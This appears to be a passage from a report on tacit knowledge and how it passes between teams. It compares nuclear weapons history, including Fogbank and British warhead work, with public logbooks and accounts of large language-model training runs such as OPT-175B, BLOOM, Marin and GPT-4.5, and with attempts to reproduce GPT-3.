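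Other states had outside help that did not include the skill itself. The Soviet Union trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers, but the Chinese remembered the Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". Iraq bought a lot of modern equipment before 1991 but still had no weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite a shortage of skilled people as its main weakness, although an Israeli air raid had also destroyed its reactor. American officials said that China gave Pakistan a proven design and that the Pakistanis still needed several years to make it work, but one of MacKenzie and Spinardi's sources doubted this account.

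Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" and will not usually stop a determined state. He also points out that a programme can borrow a lot of skill from neighbouring fields. Many American experimental physicists of the 1930s had built radios as a hobby, so they could already solder, find faults and read circuit diagrams when they joined the wartime laboratories. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* raises the question of where new nuclear states find their workforce if they are not hiring former Soviet weapons scientists. Civil nuclear power is one likely source. AI labs have a much larger pool to recruit from, since thousands of engineers have practised on open models.

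### How far a weapon could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi called their conclusion "qualified", and the qualifications are large. Anyone who started again would know that the task was possible and which approaches had worked. The first programme had neither advantage. Britain's success in 1952 helped persuade the French that a country didn't have to be a superpower to build a bomb. Collins later made a similar point when he proposed that scientists publish how hard a result was to get. A new programme could also draw on skills from civil industry, and it might need only a much cruder weapon than any state has tried to build.

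Mackenzie and Spinardi made the claim more boldly in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, calling the belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb "largely wrong". They still allowed that people who took short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly. The evidence better supports the more cautious version of their claim. A long break would make building a bomb slower and more expensive, and other states might notice the effort in time, but nothing in the record suggests that a capable state would eventually fail.

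The same argument applies to states that keep their weapons but stop testing them. Designers who have seen a full test eventually retire, while the weapons age and need new parts. At a meeting in 1993, senior Los Alamos staff worried that plenty of people would be willing to certify weapons on very little data. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) uses the sociology of science to examine what would make disarmament hard to reverse in practice.

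### Britain as an expert pupil

Britain's second attempt to build from an American design went differently, because by then Britain had its own weapons. According to a UK Government factsheet, an American law ended wartime cooperation in 1946. Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952 and its first successful thermonuclear weapons in 1957 and 1958. The Americans changed the law in 1958 and cooperation resumed, so British designers could receive American designs after more than ten years of their own work.

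Britain chose an American warhead and named its version Red Snow. According to a historical talk recounted on the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2008), Britain could not manufacture the warhead to the original specifications. The British version was too large for the American bomb casing, so it went into a casing left over from a British bomb, Yellow Sun. The designers also had little confidence in it without a nuclear test, which they could not hold because of a pause in testing.

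Expertise seems to have changed the problem for the British. Their factories could not make quite the same object, and their designers knew enough to see that the differences might matter. They also had their own casing to put the result in. Nothing in this account suggests that they misunderstood the design. A beginner with the same drawings might have trusted the altered version, or might not have managed to build it.

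This advantage is called absorptive capacity, a team's ability to use outside knowledge because of what it already knows. The later history of the hydrogen bomb loosely fits the same pattern. The Soviet Union, Britain and China each took three to five years to move from a fission weapon to a thermonuclear one, compared with seven for the United States, although France took eight. Political opposition and doubts that a hydrogen bomb would work at all also delayed the Americans, so skill explains only part of the difference.

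Two frontier labs would be much more like Britain in 1958 than Britain in 1947. Each has trained large models and can judge whether the other's methods make sense. Differences between their training stacks, such as chips, storage or data formats, are more likely to cause them trouble than failing to understand the ideas.

### Fogbank

The best-documented case of forgetting involves a material code-named Fogbank. The United States made it in the 1980s for the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles, and then closed the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life and needed more Fogbank. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, says that NNSA had kept few records of the process, almost all the staff who knew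 it had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant was still standing.

NNSA had seen the danger and planned to build a new plant early enough to allow two years of practice, experiment in the pilot plant meanwhile, and develop a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, after disputes over safety rules. Managers moved the pilot plant's money to other weapons after 2003 and restored only some of it in 2004. They dropped the substitute at the start, partly because NNSA was confident that it could make Fogbank again because it had done so before. NNSA had already warned, in its own review of an earlier warhead, that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong.

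In March 2007, the final batches of the new Fogbank turned out to have problems. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which only $22 million went to solving the production problems. Another $23 million paid for the substitute, and $24 million kept the assembly plant and its technicians ready during the delay.

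Los Alamos explained the technical cause in *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009). The finished product had depended on an impurity in the original raw material, though nobody knew this in the 1980s. When production restarted, modern purification removed the impurity, and the new material came out wrong until investigators worked out why.

This is what Collins called unrecognized knowledge, so better records or interviews with the retired staff might not have helped. The old process worked as long as it stayed the same, and an apparent improvement broke it. Something similar could happen in AI if a team inherits another lab's training data and filters it more strictly. The filter might remove text the model needed, and nobody on either team would know to look for it.

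It is less clear how much of the delay was due to lost knowledge. A commentary from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation criticized a news report for treating Fogbank as a sign of eroding expertise, and argued that the GAO findings showed terrible management instead. The auditors did blame management, and they noted that the plant's one-year delay almost exactly matched the programme's. In a reply that the Center published, NNSA said that retirements had made the work harder, but that it had solved the problems and the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

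Both explanations are probably right. NNSA had to relearn the process because knowledge had been lost, and poor management used up the time set aside for relearning. Factories in other industries also lose skill when production stops, so this kind of loss is not unique to secret work. The Fogbank case also shows that lost knowledge can be recovered. NNSA had money and could test samples, and it recovered the process without the people who first developed it.

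### Evidence that outsiders can manage

Several findings suggest that tacit knowledge is a smaller obstacle than MacKenzie and Spinardi thought. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory ran the Nth Country Experiment to see how far a newcomer could get in designing a nuclear weapon using only unclassified information. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory recruited three young physicists with doctorates, chosen for their ignorance of nuclear weapons, and they produced a credible design.

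That is strong evidence against any claim that designing a basic weapon requires years of working with an expert. We can learn much less from it about building one, since the three worked on paper and nobody built their design. Most of the trouble in the Soviet and British programmes came in making the parts. A published AI recipe has the same limit. A good engineer could write a plausible plan for a large training run from public papers, but the plan wouldn't show whether her team could keep the run going for two months.

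R. Scott Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) is a more serious challenge, because it concerns machines that states built. Kemp studied the history of about twenty countries' efforts to build gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. He found that most succeeded without foreign help, often with small teams and modest resources. These states still had to develop the skill themselves, as MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect, but ordinary engineers could do it. One likely reason is that a team can build a single centrifuge, watch it fail and try again, whereas a weapons designer gets very few full tests.

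Alexander Montgomery's *Stop Helping Me* (2013) argues that foreign assistance can slow a nuclear programme. A plausible reason is that a team waiting for a supplier's equipment and advice spends less time learning to solve its own problems. Dennis gives Libya as an extreme case. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently promised it a complete system for producing weapons, but it is unclear who in Libya could have used one, and the country would have depended on its supplier for every skill. AI labs are in less danger because they have their own experts, but a team that receives a finished training stack and an expert to call whenever it breaks may be slow to learn how it works.

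### What is different about software

The greatest difference is that people can copy software exactly. Weapons builders could never be sure that two objects were the same. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote laboratory staff on the reasons: batches of material vary, suppliers close, new rules prohibit old ingredients, and different people do the work. An AI lab can hand over exact copies of its code, its data and every setting of a past run, so any equivalent of Fogbank's impurity would be copied too.

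The copy may not work as well on a different system, though, because a training run also depends on particular chips, network equipment and versions of other companies' software. If the merged company moves the work to a different data centre, some of these will change, and the team may see a fault that its predecessors never met. It is safest to reproduce an old result on the original system first, then make changes one at a time.

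Testing is also cheaper in AI than in nuclear weapons design. Nuclear tests were rare, expensive and politically sensitive, and each one destroyed the instruments closest to it. In the mid-1980s, even yield measurements had a noticeable error. An AI team can run an ablation on a small model in hours or days and log every step. Teams would find many pieces of unrecognized knowledge this way, although some appear only at full scale, where a single run can take months.

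Over time a skill can also become what Collins calls turnkey. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, which at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built the skill into machines, which laboratories now buy and train people to use.

Exact copies and cheap tests help least with a model that nobody has trained yet. A lab that receives a rival's full recipe can repeat last year's run, but it wants to train next year's model, for which the old settings may no longer be right. That takes the kind of judgement that weapons designers needed ten years to acquire. This judgement can also fade if a merged company retires one team's training stack on the first day and moves its engineers to other work. Keeping the old stack in use until the other team has successfully changed it would take some chip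 time, but it would give both teams a reason to discuss why the stack works.

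## What public records of training runs show

A few AI teams have published the notes they made while training a model. There are now enough of these notes to check whether a lesson one team wrote down helped the next team avoid the same fault. The best-known set is the logbook of OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model that Meta trained between November 2021 and January 2022.

### Two months with OPT-175B

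Meta built OPT-175B to match GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the same size. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that Meta's engineers largely followed GPT-3's published hyperparameters, partly to reduce the risk of an unstable run. They took the settings for the model's random starting weights from Megatron-LM's public code. When they used a batch size different from GPT-3's, they did so mostly to train faster. Batch size is the amount of text a model processes between adjustments to its weights.

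The team therefore had settings from a successful run and working software, but it still spent two months repairing its own run. Training used 992 Nvidia A100 chips. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the engineers cycled out more than 100 machines. For each manual restart, they paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They estimated that the software restarted the run automatically at least 70 more times.

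The loss also diverged several times, climbing without coming back down. The engineers usually responded by going back to an earlier checkpoint and continuing with a lower learning rate. They had planned for the rate to rise over the first 2,000 steps and then fall slowly to a tenth of its peak, but they had to change it by hand repeatedly. Early on they also tightened gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient used to adjust the parameters at each step, so that one odd batch of text can't change them too much. Lowering the cap from 1.0 to 0.3 made the run steadier.

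Deciding which checkpoint to go back to was harder. OPT-175B held its parameters as 16-bit numbers, a format that loses very small values. To preserve those values, the software multiplied the loss by a scaling factor that it adjusted during the run. The engineers noticed that when the loss diverged, this factor tended to crash to zero while the signals in the model's last layer grew sharply. They began restarting from checkpoints where the factor was still at least 1.0 and after which the signals would shrink.

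They also tried plain stochastic gradient descent, a simpler method of adjusting the parameters, but training soon stopped making progress, so they switched back. Resetting the scaling factor sometimes rescued the run. Moving to a newer version of Megatron-LM reduced the growth of the signals and sped up training.

Meta released the OPT-175B logbook with the rest of its development notes, as it announced in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*. A forum post, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, describes it as 114 pages covering months of round-the-clock work by nine people. In an online discussion, a reader named nharada called it "the true secret sauce" because it contained the tricks for stable training that people don't usually publish. Another reader pointed out that this well-funded team had not made full use of its chips until more than halfway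 through the project.

### What a newcomer could have learned from the notes

The table groups twelve items from the OPT records under Collins's five reasons why knowledge fails to pass between people. The grouping is a matter of judgement, and some items could go under a different reason.

| What the OPT team recorded | Likely reason a newcomer would not know it |
|---|---|
| It could not reproduce one of GPT-3's published test scores, even using OpenAI's own service | Concealed: OpenAI's paper did not fully describe the test method |
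| Plain stochastic gradient descent soon stalled | Concealed: journals have little room for failed attempts |
| The cloud provider deleted the whole cluster by mistake | Concealed: it would embarrass a supplier |
| The Pile, a public collection of text, was full of duplicates | Mismatched salience |
| Some parts of the Pile made small test models less stable | Mismatched salience: people usually choose data for quality |
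| The text needed ad hoc cleaning of its spaces and line breaks | Mismatched salience: it seems too dull to mention |
| More than 100 machines had to go | Mismatched salience: readers of papers think about the model |
| A scaling factor of at least 1.0 marked a "healthy" restart point | Ostensive, until the team found a threshold |
| The signals in the last layer should shrink after a restart | Ostensive |
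| A clipping cap of 0.3 worked better than 1.0 | Unrecognized: 1.0 was the starting value |
| A newer version of Megatron-LM eased the growth of the signals | Unrecognized |
| When to cut the learning rate, and by how much | Close to uncognized |

An experienced colleague could have passed on any of the first seven items in a sentence. Zhang and colleagues wrote one such sentence, advising future users of the Pile to remove more duplicates.

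The team worked out the threshold for restarts during the run. Engineers noticed what several divergences had in common and turned it into a number that anyone can check. This took less than two months, but they had to see the failures first. They did not find a similar rule for cutting the learning rate. The published schedule includes every cut they made, but a reader can't work out from it how large the next cut should be on a different model.

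### BLOOM's practice run

BLOOM, a model of almost the same size, came from an open collaboration called BigScience. The *BLOOM* paper (BigScience Workshop, 2024) credits hundreds of researchers. Hugging Face, which launched the project, wrote in *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* that it was publishing this engineering account because "the hidden knowledge about how to train such models rarely gets any attention".

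BigScience lists a trial that the team ran before the main run "to learn how to deal with training instabilities". The model had 104 billion parameters and an unusually wide design. The trial was expensive, which suggests that the engineers did not expect reading about loss spikes to be enough.

The main run started on 11 March 2022 on a French public supercomputer, and BigScience (2022) expected it to last three to four months. The team had 416 chips but trained on 384, keeping 32 in reserve. One recurring fault was deadlock, in which chips wait for one another forever and the job stalls without crashing. A summary of *BLOOM* lists deadlocks and storage faults as manageable problems and notes that the team saved checkpoints often.

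The engineers also wrote a script that checked every hour whether the job was running or waiting in the queue, so nobody had to look manually. Such a check could miss a deadlock, the hardest fault to see, because a deadlocked job can still appear to be running.

### Letting software watch the run

Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, later encountered the same fault and found a better test for it. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) describes a job that hung at step 803 while its automatic "heartbeat" signal continued as normal. The team concluded that the only reliable sign of a hang was that the job stopped printing progress reports, so its new software kills any job that has printed nothing for a set time.

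One evening in May 2026, a training job hung after step 37 without an error message. Thirty minutes later, the software stopped the job, replaced one machine without confirming that it was at fault, and restarted the job within seconds. The job had reached step 296 when its allotted time ran out. The recovery didn't require anyone to be present, and another laboratory could copy the software even if its staff had never seen a hung job.

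Large companies have automated much of this work too. Foreman's figures for Llama 3, which Meta trained on about 16,000 chips, show 419 failures in 54 days, and software recovered from 99% of them. On OPT-175B, engineers had handled roughly a third of the restarts by hand. The two teams may not have counted failures in the same way, but the change is large enough to suggest that, within a few years, software has taken over most of the recovery from broken hardware that used to depend on engineers' skill.

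Keeping the training itself stable still takes skill. Argonne tried to train a model with 80 billion parameters using three different optimizers, the methods that turn gradients into adjustments, and each attempt failed within 14 steps. The engineers had first made short test runs to find a safe learning rate, but the optimizer whose range of rates had looked safest failed first, at step 5. Foreman blames the limits of a 16-bit number format in a model that wide and recommends a longer warm-up and gradient clipping, but in August 2026 he still listed the main run as failed.

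He divides the laboratory's lessons into those that carry over to other machines and those that engineers must work out again for each configuration or software version. The first group includes using spare machines, restarting automatically, and running a short test after every update of outside software, in which the team trains for 50 steps and checks that the results match the old ones exactly. The second group includes optimizer stability and the settings for communication between chips.

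### A cure the team already knew

Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, trained a model with 32 billion parameters in 2025. By June its staff had shrunk to one full-time research engineer, with occasional guidance from doctoral students. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), one researcher kept the run going all summer while mostly working on other projects. Google supplied the chips, so it had a reason to stress how few problems they caused, but the project's own records describe plenty of problems with other causes.

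Marin had scaled up a recipe that worked well for a model a quarter of the size, but the loss spiked much more often in the larger run. Some people who saw the loss curve said the run was doomed, while others told the team privately that it was probably fine. The engineers lowered the cap on gradients from 1.0 to 0.2, limited the size of each update and skipped steps that looked abnormal. The spikes continued, and after one of them the loss did not return to its previous level. Rebuilding the optimizer's internal state helped for a few thousand steps, and switching to a different optimizer helped only briefly.

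The team finally solved the problem with QK-Norm, a small addition to the attention mechanism that limits the size of certain numbers. They added it to the partly trained model at step 80,000. The loss jumped, then recovered within about 10 billion tokens and stopped spiking.

Marin's engineers had known about QK-Norm from the start. Google DeepMind and the team behind OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's open models, had both reported that it protects large models from spikes. But "we just thought it wasn't a necessary idea, not for us," Marin wrote afterwards. Its smaller model and a short trial of a larger one had trained smoothly without QK-Norm, and Meta seemed to have trained bigger models without it too.

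Anyone could read this advice, so it was not tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. The engineers had no reason to believe it applied to them until their own run failed. A colleague who had seen the same spikes at the same size might have persuaded them sooner, although the outside advice they did get was contradictory. Two merged labs will probably have this problem often, because each will hand over rules that the other has already heard of and has done well without.

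Code also sometimes spread with the help of personal advice. Marin's team copied OLMo's method for skipping abnormal training steps after a tip from the researcher Luca Soldaini. The later OLMo 3 came from a much larger team than Marin's, yet the two 32-billion-parameter models tied in overall win rate on Marin's tests. Shared methods and an occasional tip seem to have made up for much of the difference in staff.

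Marin's team also mistakenly trained a model on questions from GSM8K, a standard test of school mathematics. The questions were in a bundle of mathematics text. The engineers had changed their software to leave out the file containing them, but the cluster still held a copy from before the change. They noticed the mistake because the model scored about 22 points lower on GSM8K than the weakest model they compared it with. The leaked questions used a different layout from the test, so training on them made the model do worse on it. Marin now has checks to prevent this.

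### The same shuffling fault at three labs

A model learns best when each batch of text is a random sample of the whole collection. Every experienced team knows this, but three recent runs went wrong or fell short on this point.

Marin's software ordered the training text with a formula that sent position x to position (ax + b) mod N, where N is the number of items and a shares no factor with N. The formula uses every item once and needs almost no memory. But if a is very small or very large, items that are close together in the collection stay close together in training, so the model may train on long stretches of similar text. The engineers found this problem near step 190,000, when the training loss shifted suddenly while the loss on separate test text stayed the same. They went back to step 160,000 and switched to a formula that mixes the order more thoroughly. They also replaced the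 mathematics data, so the better results that followed were not due to the new shuffling alone.

Just after Hugging Face launched the SmolLM3 training run, the loss curve looked noisier than it had in tests. This reminded the engineers of a bug from a few years earlier, in which the software had shuffled documents but not the pieces of text within a batch. They checked their new data loader, the program that feeds text to the chips, and found that it read each document in order, so one long, low-quality file of code could fill a whole batch. They reshuffled the data in about an hour.

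Hugging Face evidently diagnosed the problem quickly because some of its people remembered the earlier bug. A new team with the same code and the same noisy curve would have had no particular reason to check the loader. But the company still launched with the fault, despite what it had learned from the earlier bug. An automatic test written after the first bug might have caught the second, even if everyone who remembered the first had left.

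The third lab, Arcee AI, trained a 400-billion-parameter model called Trinity Large. Alifatisk, a commenter on Hacker News, quotes Arcee as saying that a new method of arranging text worked well enough that the company added it mid-run. The loss then varied 2.4 times less from one step to the next. Arcee cautioned that it had also changed the data mix at that point, so a direct comparison is difficult.

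The advice to shuffle well is therefore too general to prevent the fault, because each new data loader can shuffle badly in its own way. Fixes in code are more reliable, and Marin's improved shuffle is now turnkey in Collins's sense.

### A one-line fault that looked like normal training

The bug that made Hugging Face restart SmolLM3's training was harder to detect. The tensor parallelism software gave the two chips that shared each layer the same random seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" values, so their starting weights were not independent as they should have been. The model still learned, and its loss curve looked fine.

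The engineers found the problem because they had kept intermediate checkpoints of SmolLM2, an older model with 1.7 billion parameters. The new 3-billion-parameter model was doing worse at the same stage of training. They had already tested almost every other difference between the two runs, so they suspected the code that split the layers. They trained a small model with and without the split, saw the gap at once, and fixed the problem within a day of noticing it. The fix adds a different number to the seed on each chip.

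Anyone who uses the code now benefits from that repair, but the suspicion that started the search would be harder to pass on. The curve showed no sign of the fault, so to suspect one, a team had to know how good the model should have been by then. Hugging Face knew this from its old checkpoints. If a lab deleted the other team's intermediate checkpoints after a merger to save space, it would lose one of the best ways to find such faults.

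Even a careful written account can mislead a beginner. When the playbook describes another fault, in which the data loader slowed down on long runs, it swaps the headings above the settings for the short and long tests. An engineer who has trained a model would notice that a run of "32k steps" can't have 3.2 million of them, but someone copying the settings without understanding them might not.

### GPT-4.5 and the five to ten people

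OpenAI has not published a logbook for its largest models. The nearest substitute is a recorded discussion from April 2025 in which staff members described training GPT-4.5. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes with quotations, summarizes the discussion. The project began about two years before the discussion, and the team prepared for roughly a year before starting the run. The team made several large trial runs and checked whether each planned improvement still helped as the model grew. GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort.

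OpenAI's team launched the GPT-4.5 training run with known problems unsolved, as it almost always does. Several bugs were open at once, and their symptoms seemed unrelated. The engineers voted on the most likely cause, and the actual cause got the fewest votes. It was a fault in a simple summation routine in PyTorch, the open software on which much AI training depends. OpenAI's program reached a part of the PyTorch code that most programs never use. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* adds that the fault could produce wrong results without reporting an error. When an engineer fixed the fault, all the symptoms disappeared.

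Some of the most experienced people in the field collectively ranked the right answer last in the vote, which is a reason to be cautious about expert judgement. They solved the problem because someone had the patience, as Checkhov did in Glasgow, to keep reading code that seemed unlikely to matter.

OpenAI's staff still relied on judgement to monitor the run. One speaker compared this to "reading tea leaves", since the signals were noisy and it was often unclear whether the model was healthy. About half the things that looked really bad turned out to be fine.

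One member of the team also estimated that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4. Part of the reason is that some of the necessary knowledge had been codified. OpenAI had built better software for GPT-4.5, which, according to Weights & Biases, made it possible to retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people and greater stability. GPT-4's settings were also on file, so nobody would have to repeat the experiments that led to them.

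The five to ten people in the estimate would be OpenAI's own staff, who had just finished a much larger run. The estimate covers how many experts the job needs, but not how long capable outsiders would take with the same files. Testing that would require giving OpenAI's software to another lab's engineers and having them work without help. The estimate was also a remark in a conversation, and there is no sign that OpenAI has tested it. Hugging Face's guess that two or three people could pretrain a model like Llama 3 has the same weakness, since it came from people who train models for a living.

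Marin comes closer to testing how much a team can do with other teams' files but without their help. Its engineer worked largely from other teams' published designs, data and findings, and produced a model that competed with those of much larger groups. This suggests that staff numbers have fallen in good part because more of the knowledge is written down. But the team had already trained a smaller model, and it thanked six named experts for advice on the loss spikes, along with many others who had written privately. Its model was also far smaller than a frontier model.

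The estimate is of little use for judging how much work a new model takes. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI had the files from GPT-4 and many of the people who had worked on it, and it still needed a year of preparation and hundreds of staff. Engineers from another lab would probably learn more by helping to prepare a new model than by retraining an old one.

### What nobody wrote down

A logbook can include only what the team noticed. No one at Hugging Face would have recorded giving both chips the same seed, because no one had decided to do it. Marin's engineers accidentally switched off one of their protections against spikes for several thousand steps, which may have made the instability worse. Software that automatically stores every setting helps with such mistakes because it includes the settings nobody chose, but someone still has to think to check them.

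Written conclusions also leave out the reasoning that connects them to later decisions. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* gives a short verdict on each of the project's tests. For learning-rate schedules, it rates a smooth, curved decline as best and says only that the main alternative, which holds the rate steady before lowering it, "isn't terrible". Yet the 32-billion-parameter run used a schedule of the second type. There may have been a good reason, such as not wanting to fix the length of the run in advance, but a newcomer who relied on the list would have chosen the curved decline.

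Hindsight also affects public accounts, because teams usually write them after learning which fix worked, when the rejected theories look less reasonable than they did at the time. Teams could avoid this by recording their expectations in advance. In 2026 Marin published a forecast of a large new run's final loss before launching it, and the result was better than the forecast, according to Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. On a smaller scale, engineers could note what they expect before each change to a run. A trainee could then read the record up to that point, make a guess and compare it with the expert's.

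The public records also come from an unusual group of teams. Most wanted to help other people train open models, and several were working at a given size for the first time, when faults are most common. A frontier lab that has trained dozens of large models may have automated away most of the problems described here and met others unknown to outsiders. Outsiders also can't tell how much such labs write down. OpenAI may have internal logbooks far more detailed than Meta's, or it may depend on a few people's memories. A merger partner would need to find out which before it could estimate how long the learning would take.

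## Attempts to reproduce GPT-3

A logbook records what went wrong for one team, but not how much of the trouble another lab's knowledge would have prevented. The attempts to reproduce GPT-3 are a rough test of that. In May 2020 OpenAI published the model's size, its architecture and most of its hyperparameters, but did not release the trained model, the training text or the software. Several other teams then tried to build a model as good. They had roughly the information a detailed paper can contain, and had to work out the rest, learn it from colleagues or do without it.

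### What OpenAI published and what it kept

OpenAI described its data more fully than some later complaints suggest. It gave the proportions: 60% of the training text came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and the rest from selected web pages, books and Wikipedia. It also explained how it removed poor pages. Engineers trained a simple classifier to tell trusted text from raw Common Crawl, and the classifier gave each page a score s between 0 and 1. A line of code then decided at random whether to keep the page, with a probability that works out as

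P(keep) = 1 / (2 − s)⁹

OpenAI's filter kept about 42% of pages that scored 0.9, less than 3% of those that scored 0.5, and about one in 500 of those that scored 0. OpenAI let a little unusual text through on purpose. Any competent team could have written a similar filter, but could not have checked whether it kept the same pages, because OpenAI released neither the classifier nor the text.

The training system was a bigger gap, since OpenAI did not explain the software that spread the model over thousands of chips. Nvidia's engineers filled much of this gap in April 2021, 11 months after the GPT-3 paper, when they published their own methods and added them to Megatron-LM. Nvidia had no reason to keep these methods secret. The teams behind OPT, BLOOM and several similar models built on that code. Without it, OpenAI's secrecy could have held outsiders up for years.

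### How long the others took

The table counts the months from GPT-3's publication to the end of each model's training. The dates for Jurassic-1 and PaLM are estimates.

| Model | Developer | Months after GPT-3 | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | 7 | Better |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 12 | Similar |
| PaLM | Google | 18 | Much better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 19 | Disputed |
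| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 | Worse, and much smaller |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 25 | Disputed |

OPT was the first published full-size model from developers who had openly set out to copy GPT-3. Its paper appeared about 23 months after GPT-3's, and about four months after OPT's training ended. Measured the same way as the others, Meta finished only about a month after Google.

Most of the delay had little to do with learning how to train such a model. Meta took about 78 days from the start of the project to the finished model, so it was not trying to copy GPT-3 for most of the 19 months. DeepMind was quick partly because it had begun to build larger language models before GPT-3 came out. Google had the chips and the engineers, but seems to have been less interested in building larger language models until OpenAI showed what they could do. The lags in the table are therefore upper limits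 on how long the know-how took to acquire, and the actual times were probably much shorter.

The 78 days are misleading in the other direction, because Meta's team already had experience training large models. Zhang and colleagues mention that Meta had already released ordinary models of up to 13 billion parameters, and a much larger one of a type that uses only some of its parameters at a time. The 78 days don't include the time the engineers had needed to get that far.

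EleutherAI, a volunteer research group with fewer resources, was founded to replicate GPT-3 but stopped at 20 billion parameters, using about a third of GPT-3's computing. Two people did most of the work, on chips lent by CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted to test its machines. They had already trained several models of up to 6 billion parameters. Stella Biderman, one of the two, later recalled that they also spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Like the laser builders of the 1970s, the team consulted people who had done the work before, even though it could read everything published on the subject.

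### Yang's case that OPT and BLOOM failed

In the blog post *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* (2023), Jingfeng Yang counted a model as a failure if it was about as large as GPT-3 or larger but did not match the scores in OpenAI's original paper. By that standard, OPT and BLOOM failed. Google's PaLM succeeded, but the public could not download it.

Yang drew his list of probable causes from published papers, and no one had retrained either model to test the causes one at a time. The last column of the table is a judgement about why each team went wrong and does not come from Yang.

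| Probable cause | Model | Why the team went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier to remove poor text | Both | Partly concealed: OpenAI described its filter but did not release it |
| Duplicates in the training text | OPT | Unrecognized: the text needed more cleaning than the team gave it |
| A number format with a narrow range | OPT | Unrecognized: its chips could use a safer one |
| Many changes during the run | OPT | Money: testing each change would have cost too much |
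| An extra normalization layer | BLOOM | Money, and partly unrecognized |

Yang thought outsiders struggled with filtering because OpenAI and Google had not revealed how they prepared their data. That is only half right for GPT-3, since OpenAI had written a lot about its filter. But the GPT-3 paper could not convey how much the filter mattered compared with everything else on the list. Yang also blamed BLOOM's text for being too academic and less varied than ordinary web pages. Some of that was a choice, since BigScience wanted a multilingual model and GPT-3 was mostly an English one.

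Duplication is the weakest item. Meta's engineers removed a document only if it was at least 95% similar to another, measured by the share of their combined text fragments that appeared in both. OpenAI had used the same family of methods and disclosed this. It had also deliberately repeated good text, training GPT-3 on Wikipedia about 3.4 times. Yang himself noted newer research suggesting that duplicates do less harm than people had thought.

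The number format is a better example. OPT's 16-bit format, float16, cannot hold numbers above about 65,000, so a surge in the model's internal signals can overflow it. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, covers the same range as 32-bit numbers but is less precise. Meta's A100 chips supported both. BigScience Workshop had used float16 in its practice run because its older chips did not support bfloat16, and the training diverged beyond repair. Its main run used bfloat16 on A100s and had a single loss spike, from which it quickly recovered.

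Float16 can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the older chips, so it presumably used float16 too and found a way to cope that it never explained. A Chinese team chose float16 so that its model would run on more kinds of hardware. According to *GLM-130B* (2022), the team fixed most of the numerical problems by shrinking the gradient of the model's first layer to a tenth of its size. This trick can be explained in one sentence, but Meta's engineers worked without it and spent two months fighting divergences.

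Yang suspected that Meta's repeated changes to the settings during the run had also weakened OPT. He contrasted them with PaLM, whose engineers went back about 100 steps before a spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data. Google described this method in April 2022, three months after OPT's training had ended, so Meta could not have read about it in time. It is also hard to tell whether the changes weakened the model, because an unstable run needs more of them and may produce a worse model even if every change is right. The instability may also have come from OPT's peak learning rate, which is missing from Yang's list and was twice that of BLOOM, a model of almost the same size.

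Zhang and colleagues suggested that papers usually leave such changes out because testing them properly would require a far larger budget. Cost also constrained OpenAI. A bug left some test material in GPT-3's training text, and the company decided that retraining the model would be too expensive. Because the successful original also had a known mistake, the mistakes that a weaker model's makers admit to may not be what made it weaker.

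### A fix that outlived its reason

BLOOM's extra normalization layer is the most instructive of the five causes. Such a layer rescales the signals inside a model to keep them within bounds. BigScience Workshop added one near the start of the network during the float16 practice run and found that training became much steadier. Smaller experiments showed that the layer also made the model worse at tasks it had seen no examples of. The team knew about both effects and kept the layer as a precaution.

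By then the project had also moved to bfloat16, which may have made the layer unnecessary. The engineers raised this possibility in their paper, after the model was finished. To find out beforehand, they would have had to train a very large model without the layer and see whether training stayed stable. The French state had given the project chip time worth about $3 million, and little of it could be spared for such a test.

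A lab that takes over another's recipe will inherit fixes like this one that solved real problems on earlier systems. The settings file will show that the layer is there, but not that the team added it because of a number format nobody uses any more. If the team also wrote down the reason and the date, the new lab would have grounds to try removing the layer without having to find someone who remembered why it was added.

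### What independent tests found

Yang's verdict looks too harsh compared with the main independent evaluation of the period. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models under the same conditions on 16 core sets of tasks. OPT was the most accurate open model overall, and BLOOM was near the bottom of the top ten. BigScience Workshop read the results as putting BLOOM roughly level with the original GPT-3 and behind OPT, which would mean that OPT slightly surpassed the model it was meant to copy.

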